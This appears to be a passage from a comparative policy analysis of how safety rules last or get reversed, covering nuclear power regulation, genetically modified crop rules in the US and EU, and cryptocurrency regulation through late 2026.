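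In Germany, the Fukushima accident changed nuclear policy faster than an election had. The Greens needed nearly four years in office to get the 2002 phase-out law into force, while Fukushima led a government that supported nuclear power to reverse its policy. The accident did not have the same effect everywhere. Sweden had voted to allow replacement reactors nine months before Fukushima, and it kept that decision afterward.

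The charge that safety rules protect incumbents played almost no part in ending the phase-outs, which threatened incumbents. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion for investments and production rights lost because of the 2011 law. In 2010, municipal utilities made a similar charge against Germany's decision to relax its phase-out. They had invested in new power stations and complained that letting old, paid-off reactors run longer would entrench the four big producers. The extension ended a few months later because of the Fukushima accident, not their complaint.

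### Did strict rules raise costs without making reactors safer?

Critics of nuclear regulation argue that the rules cause deaths, which is a stronger argument than that they protect incumbents. Builders in the 1970s and 1980s often had to redo finished work because requirements changed during construction, and the delays added interest to their loans. The standard of keeping radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" also has no obvious stopping point, since operators can nearly always reduce a dose a little further. When nuclear power gets too expensive, utilities may burn coal instead, which kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimates that replacing the lost nuclear power, largely with coal, caused about 1,100 additional deaths a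 year.

That estimate concerns closing reactors that were already running, so it is much better evidence against phase-outs than against licensing. To use it against a licensing rule, critics would have to show that the rule stopped a plant that somebody would otherwise have built and that coal took its place. Between 2007 and 2009, companies applied to build 25 reactors in the United States, but they dropped many of these plans as natural gas became cheap.

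Regulation explains only part of the cost of building nuclear plants. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examines five decades of American data and attributes more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings, which keep radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that increase. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

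However, soft costs are hard to separate from the costs of regulation. Inspections and paperwork take up supervisors' time, and a crew waiting for an approval looks unproductive. Regulation could therefore account for more of the cost increase than a breakdown by cost type suggests.

The rules' effect on safety is even harder to measure. No member of the American public is known to have died from radiation in an accident at a commercial reactor. Strict rules may be the reason, or reactors might have been safe enough under cheaper rules. Serious accidents are so rare that decades without such a death fit both explanations.

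Recent permits weaken the claim that the old safety standards made quick licensing impossible. In 2026 the NRC approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor after a 14-month review, and by the time it licensed a gas-cooled design it had issued three permits for advanced reactors that year (NRC, 2026). Political pressure and the ADVANCE Act probably sped up the reviews, but most of the old standards still applied because the main changes to the licensing and radiation rules were not yet final. Nobody yet knows what the reactors will cost to build.

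## Genetically modified crops in the United States and Europe

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Most GM crops that farmers grow resist insects or tolerate weedkillers. The United States and the European Union both wrote rules for GM organisms between 1986 and 1990. The United States loosened its rules within a few years, while the EU tightened its rules and kept them largely intact for a quarter of a century. GM crops have never caused an accident like Chernobyl, so disasters cannot explain the difference.

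### The recombinant DNA guidelines

The first rules covered laboratories. In 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might spread among people. Scientists debated precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines.

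The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory where workers followed careful practices, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks, where workers showered before leaving. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could barely survive outdoors. Researchers who cloned random fragments of monkey or human DNA needed a P4 laboratory, or a P3 laboratory with an even safer strain of bacteria. NIH banned six types of experiment, including the release of engineered organisms into the environment. Institutions that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, and companies did so voluntarily.

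NIH relaxed these requirements as evidence came in. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not realistically become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then tested the original fear by putting the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into the bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They found the viral DNA far less infectious in this form than the virus was on its own. NIH lowered its containment levels in January 1979 and again in 1980, and in 1981 it exempted most work with the standard strain. In 1982 it dropped the outright bans, but its advisory committee rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. Universities still follow a version of the guidelines.

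On the outcome scale, the guidelines count as weakened less than three years after they began. That label is accurate, but readers could mistake the change for a defeat for safety, when the regulator had mostly learned that the danger was smaller than it had feared. NIH could also revise the guidelines itself by publishing a notice. A statute would probably have been slower to relax, but Congress passed none of the more than a dozen bills it considered on the subject in the late 1970s.

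### Monsanto asks for regulation

The guidelines did not fit companies that wanted to plant engineered organisms in open fields. In 1983 NIH approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the test because NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects. Companies could now expect a lawsuit over every new product, and no agency was clearly in charge.

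In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided regulation among three agencies under existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate food, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) would regulate plants that might act as pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency would regulate pesticides, later including those that plants make themselves. The agencies were to judge the product and its risks, regardless of the technique used to make it. In 1987 USDA began requiring permits for field tests of plants that contained DNA from a plant pest. This covered most GM crops, because developers usually inserted genes using a bacterium that infects plants.

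Monsanto, then a chemical company moving into seeds, wanted federal oversight. Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen (2001) reported in *Biotechnology Food*, a New York Times investigation, that four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George H. W. Bush late in 1986 to ask for it. One of them recalled that the company had no products to sell yet, but "we bugged him for regulation". The executives thought the public would not trust the new foods without a government agency behind them.

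The meeting took place months after the White House published the framework, so it cannot have led to the framework's creation, though it may have affected how firmly the agencies applied it. The account also relies partly on what executives remembered 15 years later. Henry Miller, who ran the FDA's biotechnology office until 1994, has long argued that big agricultural companies wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors. The companies could have wanted both public trust and fewer competitors, but their desire for public trust is better documented.

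When Vice President George H. W. Bush toured a Monsanto laboratory in May 1987 and heard about the wait for a field-test permit, he told his hosts, "We're in the dereg business." In May 1992, when Bush was president, the FDA announced that it would treat most GM foods like any other food. Developers would need approval before sale only if they had added something substantially new, such as an unfamiliar protein. They could consult the FDA voluntarily, and in practice they did. In 1993 the USDA let developers of six common crops notify it of field tests instead of getting a permit, and it began allowing developers to petition for a crop to be removed from its oversight altogether.

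According to the New York Times investigation, Monsanto had by then decided it wanted to reach the market faster, and the government again gave the company what it wanted. This complicates the "bootleggers and Baptists" prediction that rules with support from big business last. The division of labor among the three agencies has lasted 40 years, but the demanding parts of the system began to loosen within about six years, when the largest company no longer wanted them.

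### What approval costs, and whom the cost favors

Most estimates of the cost of approval rely on data from the companies that pay it. Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford (2007), in *Compliance costs for regulatory approval of new biotech crops*, used confidential company records on GM maize. The consultancies Phillips McDougall (2011) and AgbioInvestor (2022) surveyed the largest developers for CropLife International, the industry's trade association.

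| Estimate | What it covers | Total cost per trait | Regulatory part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues | Insect-resistant or weedkiller-tolerant maize | Not estimated | About $6–15 million |
| Phillips McDougall | Traits introduced 2008–2012 | $136 million | $35 million (26%) |
| AgbioInvestor | Traits introduced 2017–2022 | $115 million | $43 million (38%) |

CropLife campaigns for lighter rules, so it has a reason to publish high numbers. Its figures also include approvals in several importing countries, because a seed company cannot sell a maize variety that American farmers are unable to export. Repealing US rules could therefore save only part of the $43 million.

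Even the lowest estimate is a lot of money for a university or a start-up. For a company that expects to sell a trait across 30 million hectares of maize, $40 million comes to little more than a dollar per hectare in a single season. For someone breeding an improved lettuce for 100,000 hectares, it comes to $400 per hectare. The cost therefore favors big crops as well as big companies, which may help explain why developers have concentrated on maize, soybeans and cotton.

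A few small developers did bring GM crops to market. Calgene, a Californian start-up, won FDA clearance in 1994 for a slow-softening tomato, the first GM food sold in American shops. The tomato failed largely because it was expensive to grow and ship, and Monsanto bought Calgene. University and government researchers developed the virus-resistant papaya that Hawaiian farmers have grown since 1998.

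Others have waited years. In January 2020, a college of the State University of New York asked USDA to deregulate an American chestnut engineered to survive a fungal blight. USDA agreed on August 28, 2026, according to *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance* (Bergeson, 2026). The regulator did not cause all of the delay, since the researchers discovered in 2023 that they had mixed up two lines of trees.

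The best test of whether approval costs kept small developers out comes from Argentina, which decided in 2015 to treat many gene-edited plants as conventional ones. Gene editing changes a plant's existing DNA at a chosen spot, often without adding foreign DNA. *Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics* (Whelan, Gutti and Lema, 2020) found that multinationals had dominated applications for GM crops, while smaller firms and public institutes developed most of the gene-edited products. Lighter regulation does not explain the whole difference, because gene editing is also a cheaper technique. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Argentine rules.

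Approval costs have probably helped large seed companies, though patents and many mergers also concentrated the industry. By AgbioInvestor's figures, a large company would still spend about $72 million to develop a new trait if regulation cost nothing. There is much less evidence that large companies tried to keep approval costs high, and after the 1980s they mostly lobbied for lighter rules.

### The 2020 exemptions and the court

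In 2004 USDA's plant health agency, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), said it would revisit its rules. It published a proposal in 2008 but adopted a final rule only in May 2020, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024). The rule exempted plants with certain single changes that a breeder could have made by conventional methods, such as deleting a stretch of DNA or copying a gene from a related plant. Developers could decide for themselves whether a plant qualified, though many asked APHIS to confirm, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture*.

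The agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue, promised that the rule would streamline innovation, while opponents said that most engineered plants would escape review (FERN's *Judge overturns USDA rule on genetically engineered plants*). Farm and environmental groups sued in 2021, and the Biden administration defended the rule it had inherited from the Trump administration.

On December 2, 2024, Judge James Donato struck the rule down, mainly because APHIS had not justified the exemptions. Agri-Pulse's *Court blocks updated USDA regs for genetic engineering* reports that the agency had relied on a 1989 study from the National Academy of Sciences and ignored a less reassuring one from 2002. Donato did not decide whether the exempted plants were dangerous. APHIS could in principle adopt similar exemptions with a better explanation.

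The ruling left in place the exemptions that APHIS had already granted to at least 99 plants (Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*). APHIS brought back its older procedures between January and March 2025 (APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*). Those procedures were not especially strict. They covered only plants with a connection to plant pests, so APHIS had already told the developers of many gene-edited plants that they needed no permit.

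USDA's 1987 field-test rules thus count as weakened in 1993 and again in 2020, then largely restored to their 1990s form by a court. People made the incumbent-protection charge in this fight too, but they wanted stricter rules. Jim Goodman, board chair of the National Family Farm Coalition, one of the plaintiffs, said family farms had "struggled under the control of the corporate agrochemical industry" (Friends of the Earth's *Court Rules for Regulating GE Crops*). The coalition also republished a Newsweek report that the industry had lobbied for the exemption.

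### How the EU stopped approving GM crops

The EU's first law on releasing GM organisms, passed in 1990, let companies apply for approval crop by crop. The first imports were badly timed. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. American GM soybeans began arriving that autumn, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary ones. Within three years the big British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

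From October 1998 the EU approved no new GM crops because enough national governments refused to vote for them, though no EU law stopped approvals. In June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labeling and tracing.

The first of those rules, a 2001 directive, required an environmental risk assessment before release, monitoring afterward and renewal of each approval after at most ten years. Two regulations in 2003 added a safety review of GM food and animal feed by a new European agency and required companies to trace GM ingredients through the supply chain. Any food with more than 0.9 percent GM content in an ingredient needed a label, but meat, milk and eggs from animals given GM feed were exempt.

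The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU resumed approvals in May 2004, and in 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the earlier halt had caused "undue delay". The panel also found that bans in six member countries lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe. Nor did it find fault with the EU's approval laws themselves, so the EU could comply by processing applications under the existing laws. Canada and Argentina later settled, and the United States never imposed the trade penalties it had threatened.

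Approvals resumed mainly for imports. Governments rarely reached the majority required to approve or reject a crop, which left the European Commission to approve it by default. For most of this period, European farmers have been able to plant only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998 and that grows mostly in Spain. In 2015 the EU gave its members the right to ban cultivation on grounds other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. Seventeen countries and four regions in two others used that right within months.

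### Why the regime lasted

The voting rules protected the EU's laws from changes of government, because an election in one country changes only one of more than two dozen votes. A new US administration, by contrast, can rewrite agency rules. Only the Commission could propose a new EU law, and it had little reason to propose one that would probably fail.

The regime also avoided harming the one European industry that might have fought it hardest. Livestock farmers depend on imported soybeans, most of them GM, and the approval system allowed those imports. Meat from animals fed GM soy needed no label, so shoppers had little reason to object. A ban on imports would have been stricter, but it probably wouldn't have lasted nearly as long.

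Meanwhile, the regime lost opponents and gained supporters. BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters from Germany to North Carolina in 2012, and the next year Monsanto withdrew most of its applications to grow GM crops in Europe. Companies with no European GM business to defend had less reason to lobby for one. Food producers built brands on being GM-free. This is policy feedback, although consumer distrust and the supermarkets' decisions came before the 2003 laws and would have created some of the GM-free market anyway.

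### Gene editing and the 2026 law

A French farmers' union brought a case to establish how the EU regulated newer techniques such as gene editing, and in July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the 2001 directive covered organisms made with new mutation techniques. Plants with a tiny edit therefore faced the same procedure as plants with a bacterial gene. National governments asked the Commission for a study, which it published in 2021, and the Commission proposed a new law in July 2023.

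The law passed on June 17, 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides gene-edited plants into two categories:

- Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. Once an authority has verified this, the GM laws no longer apply to them.
- Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, which stay under the GM laws. So do all plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide, however small the edit.

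Crops that contain genes from species they cannot breed with remain under the old laws. The new regulation has been in force since July 16, 2026, but it applies only from July 17, 2028, and gene-edited plants stay under the old laws until then. The European Commission still has to write the detailed procedures. On the outcome scale, the EU has kept its rules for traditional GM crops and has voted to weaken them for many gene-edited ones.

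The vote among national governments was close. The Council of the EU (2026) recorded in April that Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. The 18 governments in favor represented 66.59 percent of the EU's population, according to Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs*, and they needed 65 percent. The law would have failed if any one supporting country with more than about eight million people had abstained.

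Twenty years of trade pressure had not achieved this. One difference was the technology. Laboratories can usually detect a foreign gene, but they cannot tell some edited plants from natural mutants, so inspectors could not reliably enforce the old rules on imports. The coalition also changed. Earlier GM crops had mainly promised profits to American companies, whereas European breeders and farmers expected to use gene editing themselves. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that a group of 30 European farm and food organizations welcomed the law. Lawmakers also kept weedkiller-tolerant crops, the most disliked products, under the strict rules.

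Supporters of the old rules have gone to court. Slovakia and a group that includes the German organic breeders Dottenfelder Bio-Saat filed separate suits, both published in September 2026 (GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, cited health fears and said that the law was once again only about business (Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026)). ARGE Gentechnik-frei (2026), which represents Austria's GM-free food producers, backed the Slovak suit. It complains that most gene-edited products will not have to be labeled or traced, which makes it harder for its members to guarantee that their own food is GM-free. These producers have a commercial interest in the old rules, but they are hardly the dominant firms usually accused of using regulation to keep out competitors.

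### Opposition to the crops and opposition to the rules

People who distrust GM food usually want the rules kept or tightened, while those who want them relaxed are mostly seed companies, plant scientists and farmers who hope to use the technology. The term "GM backlash" could describe either group, but only the second threatens the rules. In Europe, public anger at the technology kept the safety rules in place.

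Public distrust does not guarantee strict rules, however. In a Pew Research Center survey from 2019 and 2020, 38 percent of Americans said GM foods were unsafe to eat and 27 percent said they were safe. Among Italians, 62 percent called them unsafe. American regulators had loosened their rules decades earlier, before most shoppers had heard of GM food, and no food scandal on the scale of mad cow disease had led the public to distrust regulators.

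Europeans also seem to have become less worried about GM food before the law changed. In 2010, 66 percent of people in an EU survey said they were worried about GM organisms in food. In 2019, when a similar survey asked people to choose their main food concerns from a list, 27 percent chose GM ingredients. The questions are too different for the surveys to show the size of the decline, since a person can worry about GM food and still worry more about five other things. But the low ranking may matter more to politicians than how many people say they are worried, because it suggests that few voters will punish a government for relaxing the rules.

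## Cryptocurrency rules in the United States and Europe

A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can own and trade without a bank, because a shared network of computers records who owns what. Rules for crypto businesses mostly protect money. They are meant to stop exchanges from losing or stealing customers' assets, stop sellers from lying about tokens, and keep a crypto firm's failure from spreading to banks.

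The harm is milder than that from a reactor accident. Most people who lose money on crypto chose to take a risk, and courts can sometimes return the money. When the exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing. In its bankruptcy plan, FTX later promised nearly all of them full repayment at November 2022 prices, though they missed the large rise that followed.

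The politics of crypto is closer to the politics of other new technologies. Officials stretched old statutes to cover it, and a few rich companies had the most to lose. Crypto is therefore a useful example of how governments undo rules, but it provides only weak evidence about how voters react when lives are at risk.

### New York's license

In February 2014 Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, collapsed and reported about 850,000 bitcoins missing. New York's Department of Financial Services proposed a license for crypto businesses that July and issued the final rule in June 2015. The license, known as the BitLicense, covers firms that store, exchange or issue virtual currency for New Yorkers. They must hold capital, keep customers' assets in full, check for money laundering and get approval before launching a materially new product.

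Small firms said that only well-funded companies could afford this. The application fee was $5,000, but the exchange Bitstamp put its total cost of applying at about $100,000. Kraken, ShapeShift and several other companies stopped serving New York that summer. Three years later the department had approved only nine firms. By then Benjamin Lawsky, the official behind the license, had left to start a consulting firm, and the criticism had continued.

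The license clearly made entry harder, but there is much less evidence that incumbents designed it. Circle, which received the first license, had warned that the 2014 draft might force it to block New York customers. The department then softened the draft by exempting people who only write software and adding a conditional license for firms that could not yet meet every requirement.

In 2020 the department encouraged newcomers to use the conditional license by working with a firm it had already approved. The first to do so was PayPal, which was already an established company. This route is cheaper than a full application, but it lets the approved firm decide which newcomers to help.

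The license has survived for more than 11 years. A bitcoin entrepreneur sued to overturn it and lost. New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, called for its abolition in 2022 but had no power over it. That same year the state let the department charge licensed firms for the cost of supervising them, and the department has since added guidance on stablecoins, custody and the listing of new tokens. The license counts as strengthened on the outcome scale. But Democrats have held the governorship the whole time, so the license has not been tested by a change of party.

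FTX's collapse gave the license's defenders a good argument, because FTX's American exchange had no license and New Yorkers could not use it. But Gemini, which the department did supervise, offered a lending program that froze withdrawals in November 2022, and customers waited until 2024 to get more than $1 billion back.

### The bill that FTX backed

By 2022 FTX was one of the world's largest exchanges, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was lobbying for federal rules. He supported the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which Senators Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat, and John Boozman, a Republican, introduced that August. The bill would have put trading in tokens such as bitcoin under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets. Trading platforms would have had to register and keep customers' assets separate from their own.

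The fiercest objections came from developers of decentralized exchanges, software that settles trades automatically without a company holding the customers' tokens. A registration requirement only works if there is a company to register. Developers feared that the bill's broad definition of a platform would in effect ban their products and leave the market to centralized exchanges like FTX. Their suspicions were confirmed in October, when Bankman-Fried published proposed industry standards suggesting that websites connecting American consumers to such software might need a license.

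The accusation soon had consequences outside Congress. On November 6, Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its holdings of FTX's token. He added that he wouldn't support people who "lobby against other industry players behind their backs". The announcement helped set off a run on FTX, which filed for bankruptcy five days later. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2023, so it counts as blocked before enactment.

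The charge that the bill protected incumbents had already hurt it, but after the collapse of its best-known backer, it is impossible to know whether the charge alone would have stopped it. The episode also exposes a weakness in Yandle's theory, which treats rich incumbents as a rule's most dependable defenders, because police arrested this one within weeks.

### What the new administration undid

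Under President Biden, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, held that most tokens were securities, like shares, and that exchanges selling them were breaking the law. Donald Trump sought the industry's support in the 2024 campaign. The crypto fund Fairshake spent $40 million on a single Senate race that year, according to CoinDesk (2024). The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, left on the day Trump took office.

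#### The accounting guidance

In March 2022, SEC staff told companies holding customers' crypto to record it on their own balance sheets as both an asset and a liability. The staff wanted investors to see the risk that a company might lose the tokens, or that a bankruptcy court might treat them as the company's property.

The guidance mattered most to banks, which must hold capital in proportion to their assets. Suppose a bank has to keep capital equal to 5 percent of its assets and wants to store $10 billion of customers' bitcoin. Under the guidance, it would need another $500 million of capital, even though the bitcoin belongs to its customers. A crypto company outside the banking rules would need no extra capital. The guidance therefore shielded specialist crypto firms from competition by banks.

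Axios' *Crypto goes to Washington* (2024) called the SEC's guidance unpopular with "pretty much everyone", including members of both parties. Both houses of Congress voted in May 2024 to cancel it under the Congressional Review Act, but Biden vetoed the resolution. The SEC withdrew the guidance on January 23, 2025, three days after the inauguration and less than three years after issuing it. The withdrawal required no public consultation. Companies still have to apply ordinary accounting standards on likely losses, but those standards existed before the guidance, so the withdrawal counts as a reversal.

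#### The lawsuits

The SEC sued the two largest exchanges serving Americans, Binance and Coinbase, in June 2023. It dropped the Coinbase case in February 2025, a case against Kraken in March and the Binance case in May. Congress had not changed the securities laws on which the cases rested, so the SEC weakened the rules by not enforcing them. This will be unusually hard to reverse, because the SEC agreed to dismissals that bar it from bringing the same claims again. A stricter chair could sue these companies only over new conduct.

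#### The broker rule

A 2021 infrastructure law required crypto brokers to report their customers' sales to the tax authorities, as stockbrokers do. To implement it, the Treasury Department published a rule in July 2024 for exchanges that hold customers' tokens, and another on December 30, three weeks before the change of president, for websites that connect people to decentralized exchanges.

Congress canceled the second rule under the Congressional Review Act, and Trump signed the resolution in April 2025. The Senate had passed it 70 to 28, with many Democrats in favor. The first rule is still in force because it was issued too early for Congress to cancel it the same way.

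Timing does not fully explain the difference. The December rule required people who run a website to collect names and tax details from strangers whose tokens they never held, and many legislators thought that was unworkable. It was also meant to help collect taxes, so it is a safety rule only in a loose sense. Still, small developers got relief while large exchanges had to keep doing their paperwork, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a repeal campaign led by big business if the incumbent-protection charge were right.

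### A new statute, and a bill that stalled

The same political turn produced a new safety law, the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025. It covers stablecoins, which are tokens that are supposed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back every dollar of stablecoins with a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets. They must publish their reserves each month and may not pay interest. Issuers with no more than $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding can choose state supervision if the state's rules are similar enough to the federal ones.

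The first attempt to bring the bill to the Senate floor failed by 48 votes to 49 (American Banker, *Stablecoin bill fails procedural vote as Democrats back out*), because Democrats objected to the Trump family's crypto businesses. After changes to the text, enough of them supported the bill for it to pass. Regulators were still writing the detailed rules a year after enactment (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2026, *Senate Negotiates Clarity Act, GENIUS Act Implementation Continues*). The Act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027, so its durability is still untested.

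The industry wanted a second statute more, because for years no law had settled which tokens the SEC regulated and which the CFTC did. FIT 21, a 2024 House bill, would have divided them partly by how decentralized they were, though The Regulatory Review's *Will a Republican Trifecta Bring Clearer Crypto Regulation?* (2025) noted that the status of tokens with mixed features would have remained unclear. Its successor, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, passed the House by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. The Senate Banking Committee advanced it by 15 votes to 9 in May 2026, according to Brave New Coin's *Senate Banking Committee Advances CLARITY Act in 15-9 Vote*.

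It then ran into two disputes. Democrats wanted ethics provisions aimed at officials with crypto interests, and negotiations over these failed in July 2026, according to Steptoe's *Clarity Delayed*. Banks fought a clause that would have let crypto companies offer rewards to people who hold stablecoins. Long (2026) reports that they complained openly about competition for deposits, and that the American Bankers Association asked its members' chief executives to press senators for tighter language. The banks also had a public-interest argument, because a run from bank deposits into stablecoins could do real damage. Among the disputes over American crypto rules, this is the clearest case of incumbents asking for a restriction on newer rivals.

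On September 15 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans were opposed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Public Citizen, a consumer group, announced the result under the headline *Senate Rejects Corrupt Crypto Bill*. The Democrats' victory in the November elections made passage less likely. In mid-November the bill's supporters were still trying to win over Democrats by arguing that they had closed a loophole, according to Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026). The bill expires if the Senate has not acted by January 3, 2027. One crypto executive expects no progress before 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (2026).

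Federal agencies have meanwhile acted on their own. In July 2026, Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the SEC was preparing rules that would create new ways to raise money with tokens and let brokers hold crypto for customers. The SEC was also working on an exemption from securities rules for some token offerings. But a later SEC can rewrite whatever this one adopts, a drawback for the companies that is reflected in the headline of Insurance Journal's *Trump Agencies to Set Crypto Policy as Bill Stalls, Limiting Industry's Gains* (2026).

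### Correction, or lost protection?

Supporters of the reversals say that the SEC had been making policy through lawsuits. Its cases relied on *SEC v. Howey*, a 1946 Supreme Court decision under which a security can include any scheme in which people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. This test is hard to apply to a token that trades among strangers, and judges disagreed. In July 2023 one federal judge in New York ruled that the company Ripple had not sold securities when it sold its token to anonymous buyers on exchanges. Weeks later another judge in the same court rejected that reasoning in a different case.

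Companies had asked for clear rules and not received them. In 2022 Coinbase petitioned the SEC to write some, and the SEC refused. In January 2025 a federal appeals court found that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal. A judge in Utah penalized the agency in 2024 for misleading the court in another crypto case. On this evidence, critics had a good case against the SEC's methods. Firms cannot plan if they learn what the law requires only by being sued, and large firms suffer least because they can afford years of litigation.

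The argument against dropping the lawsuits is that the SEC put nothing in their place. It had accused Binance of commingling customers' money and misleading investors about its controls against manipulation, and no court ever decided whether either accusation was true. Crypto exchanges often combine jobs that stock markets keep separate, such as running the market, holding the assets and trading on their own account, as FTX did. Even if its legal theory was weak, the SEC could have kept the fraud claims and asked for rules on the rest.

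In late November 2026, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen asked the SEC to withdraw two crypto measures that they think would further weaken investor protection and open loopholes (Ishtiaque 2026, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*).

The two sides are partly talking about different actions. The withdrawn accounting guidance was a crude rule that kept well-supervised banks out of the business, and it seems to have given customers little protection. The dismissals are harder to defend, because the SEC permanently gave up its claims before Congress had passed a law to replace them. But the old approach was not very successful. FTX grew and collapsed while the SEC was at its most aggressive, although the exchange that lost most of the money was in the Bahamas, where the SEC could not easily act against it.

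### The European Union's regulation

The European Union wrote a new law for crypto while the SEC was suing under existing laws. The European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation, or MiCA, in 2020, and the European Parliament approved it in April 2023 by 517 votes to 38. MiCA's stablecoin rules have applied since June 2024 and the rest since December 2024.

Under MiCA, a crypto company needs a license from one EU member country and can then operate in all of them. It must keep customers' assets apart from its own and hold minimum capital of €50,000 to €150,000, depending on its services. Anyone offering a new token to the public must publish a document describing it, unless the offer is below €1 million a year. MiCA doesn't cover services with no company behind them, so it avoided the fight over decentralized exchanges that had hurt the FTX-backed bill.

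MiCA has helped some firms at others' expense. Circle obtained authorization for its stablecoins in 2024. Tether, which issues the world's largest stablecoin, declined to apply and objected to the requirement to keep much of its reserves in banks. Big exchanges had stopped offering its token to European customers by the end of March 2025. The larger firm lost out here, so MiCA did not simply protect the biggest incumbent, although Tether could have complied.

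There has been no serious attempt to repeal MiCA. The main complaint from national regulators in France, Italy and Austria was that some other countries granted licenses too easily, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving supervision of crypto companies to an EU agency. But MiCA is still new, and because countries could give existing firms until July 2026 to get a license, some companies have been subject to the full rules for only five months.

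### Why some rules lasted and others did not

| Measure | Legal form | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York license (2015) | State agency regulation | Strengthened |
| FTX-backed bill (2022) | Bill | Blocked before enactment |
| SEC accounting guidance (2022) | Agency guidance | Reversed |
| SEC policy on exchanges | Lawsuits under older statutes | Weakened |
| Tax reporting, exchanges that hold tokens (July 2024) | Federal agency rule | Kept |
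| Tax reporting, decentralized exchanges (December 2024) | Federal agency rule | Reversed before it applied |
| GENIUS Act (2025) | Federal statute | Passed, not yet fully in effect |
| MiCA (2023) | EU regulation | Kept |

The legal form of the measures explains well how quickly they were reversed. Guidance was withdrawn within three days, lawsuits were dropped within months, and Congress repealed a late rule by simple majority. Legal form does not explain why New York's license has outlasted everything the SEC tried, since the license is an ordinary agency regulation that a hostile superintendent could repeal without the legislature.

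Industry money explains less than the timing of the 2024 election suggests. The industry later had more money and the president's support, but it could not get the Clarity Act through the Senate. Davis-Diver (2026) writes in *The Big Crypto Whiff* that this defeat came despite unparalleled spending on the midterm elections. Money may have helped change who ran the SEC, but how much the new leaders could undo depended on the law they inherited.

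The lack of a settled statute best explains what happened at the SEC. Since no law specified which tokens were securities, the agency's policy rested entirely on interpretation, and a new chair could adopt a different one. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) makes the general point that crypto regulation can change with control of the White House. Coinbase, a former SEC target, already had friendly regulators but lobbied for a statute because it wanted terms that would remain after those regulators left. Its vice chair told NPR, "Whether you love crypto or you hate crypto, you should want it regulated."

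However, Congress extended the broker reporting duty to crypto in 2021, and that law is still in force, so the lack of a statute does not explain why the broker rule failed. The rule, which covered decentralized exchanges, was overturned because the Treasury finished it late and few legislators would defend it.

There may also be a simpler explanation than these three, which is that a different party took power in Washington but not in New York State. These cases don't separate the effect of the license's design from the effect of eleven years of Democratic governors. MiCA, like the EU's laws on GM crops, does not depend on any single election.

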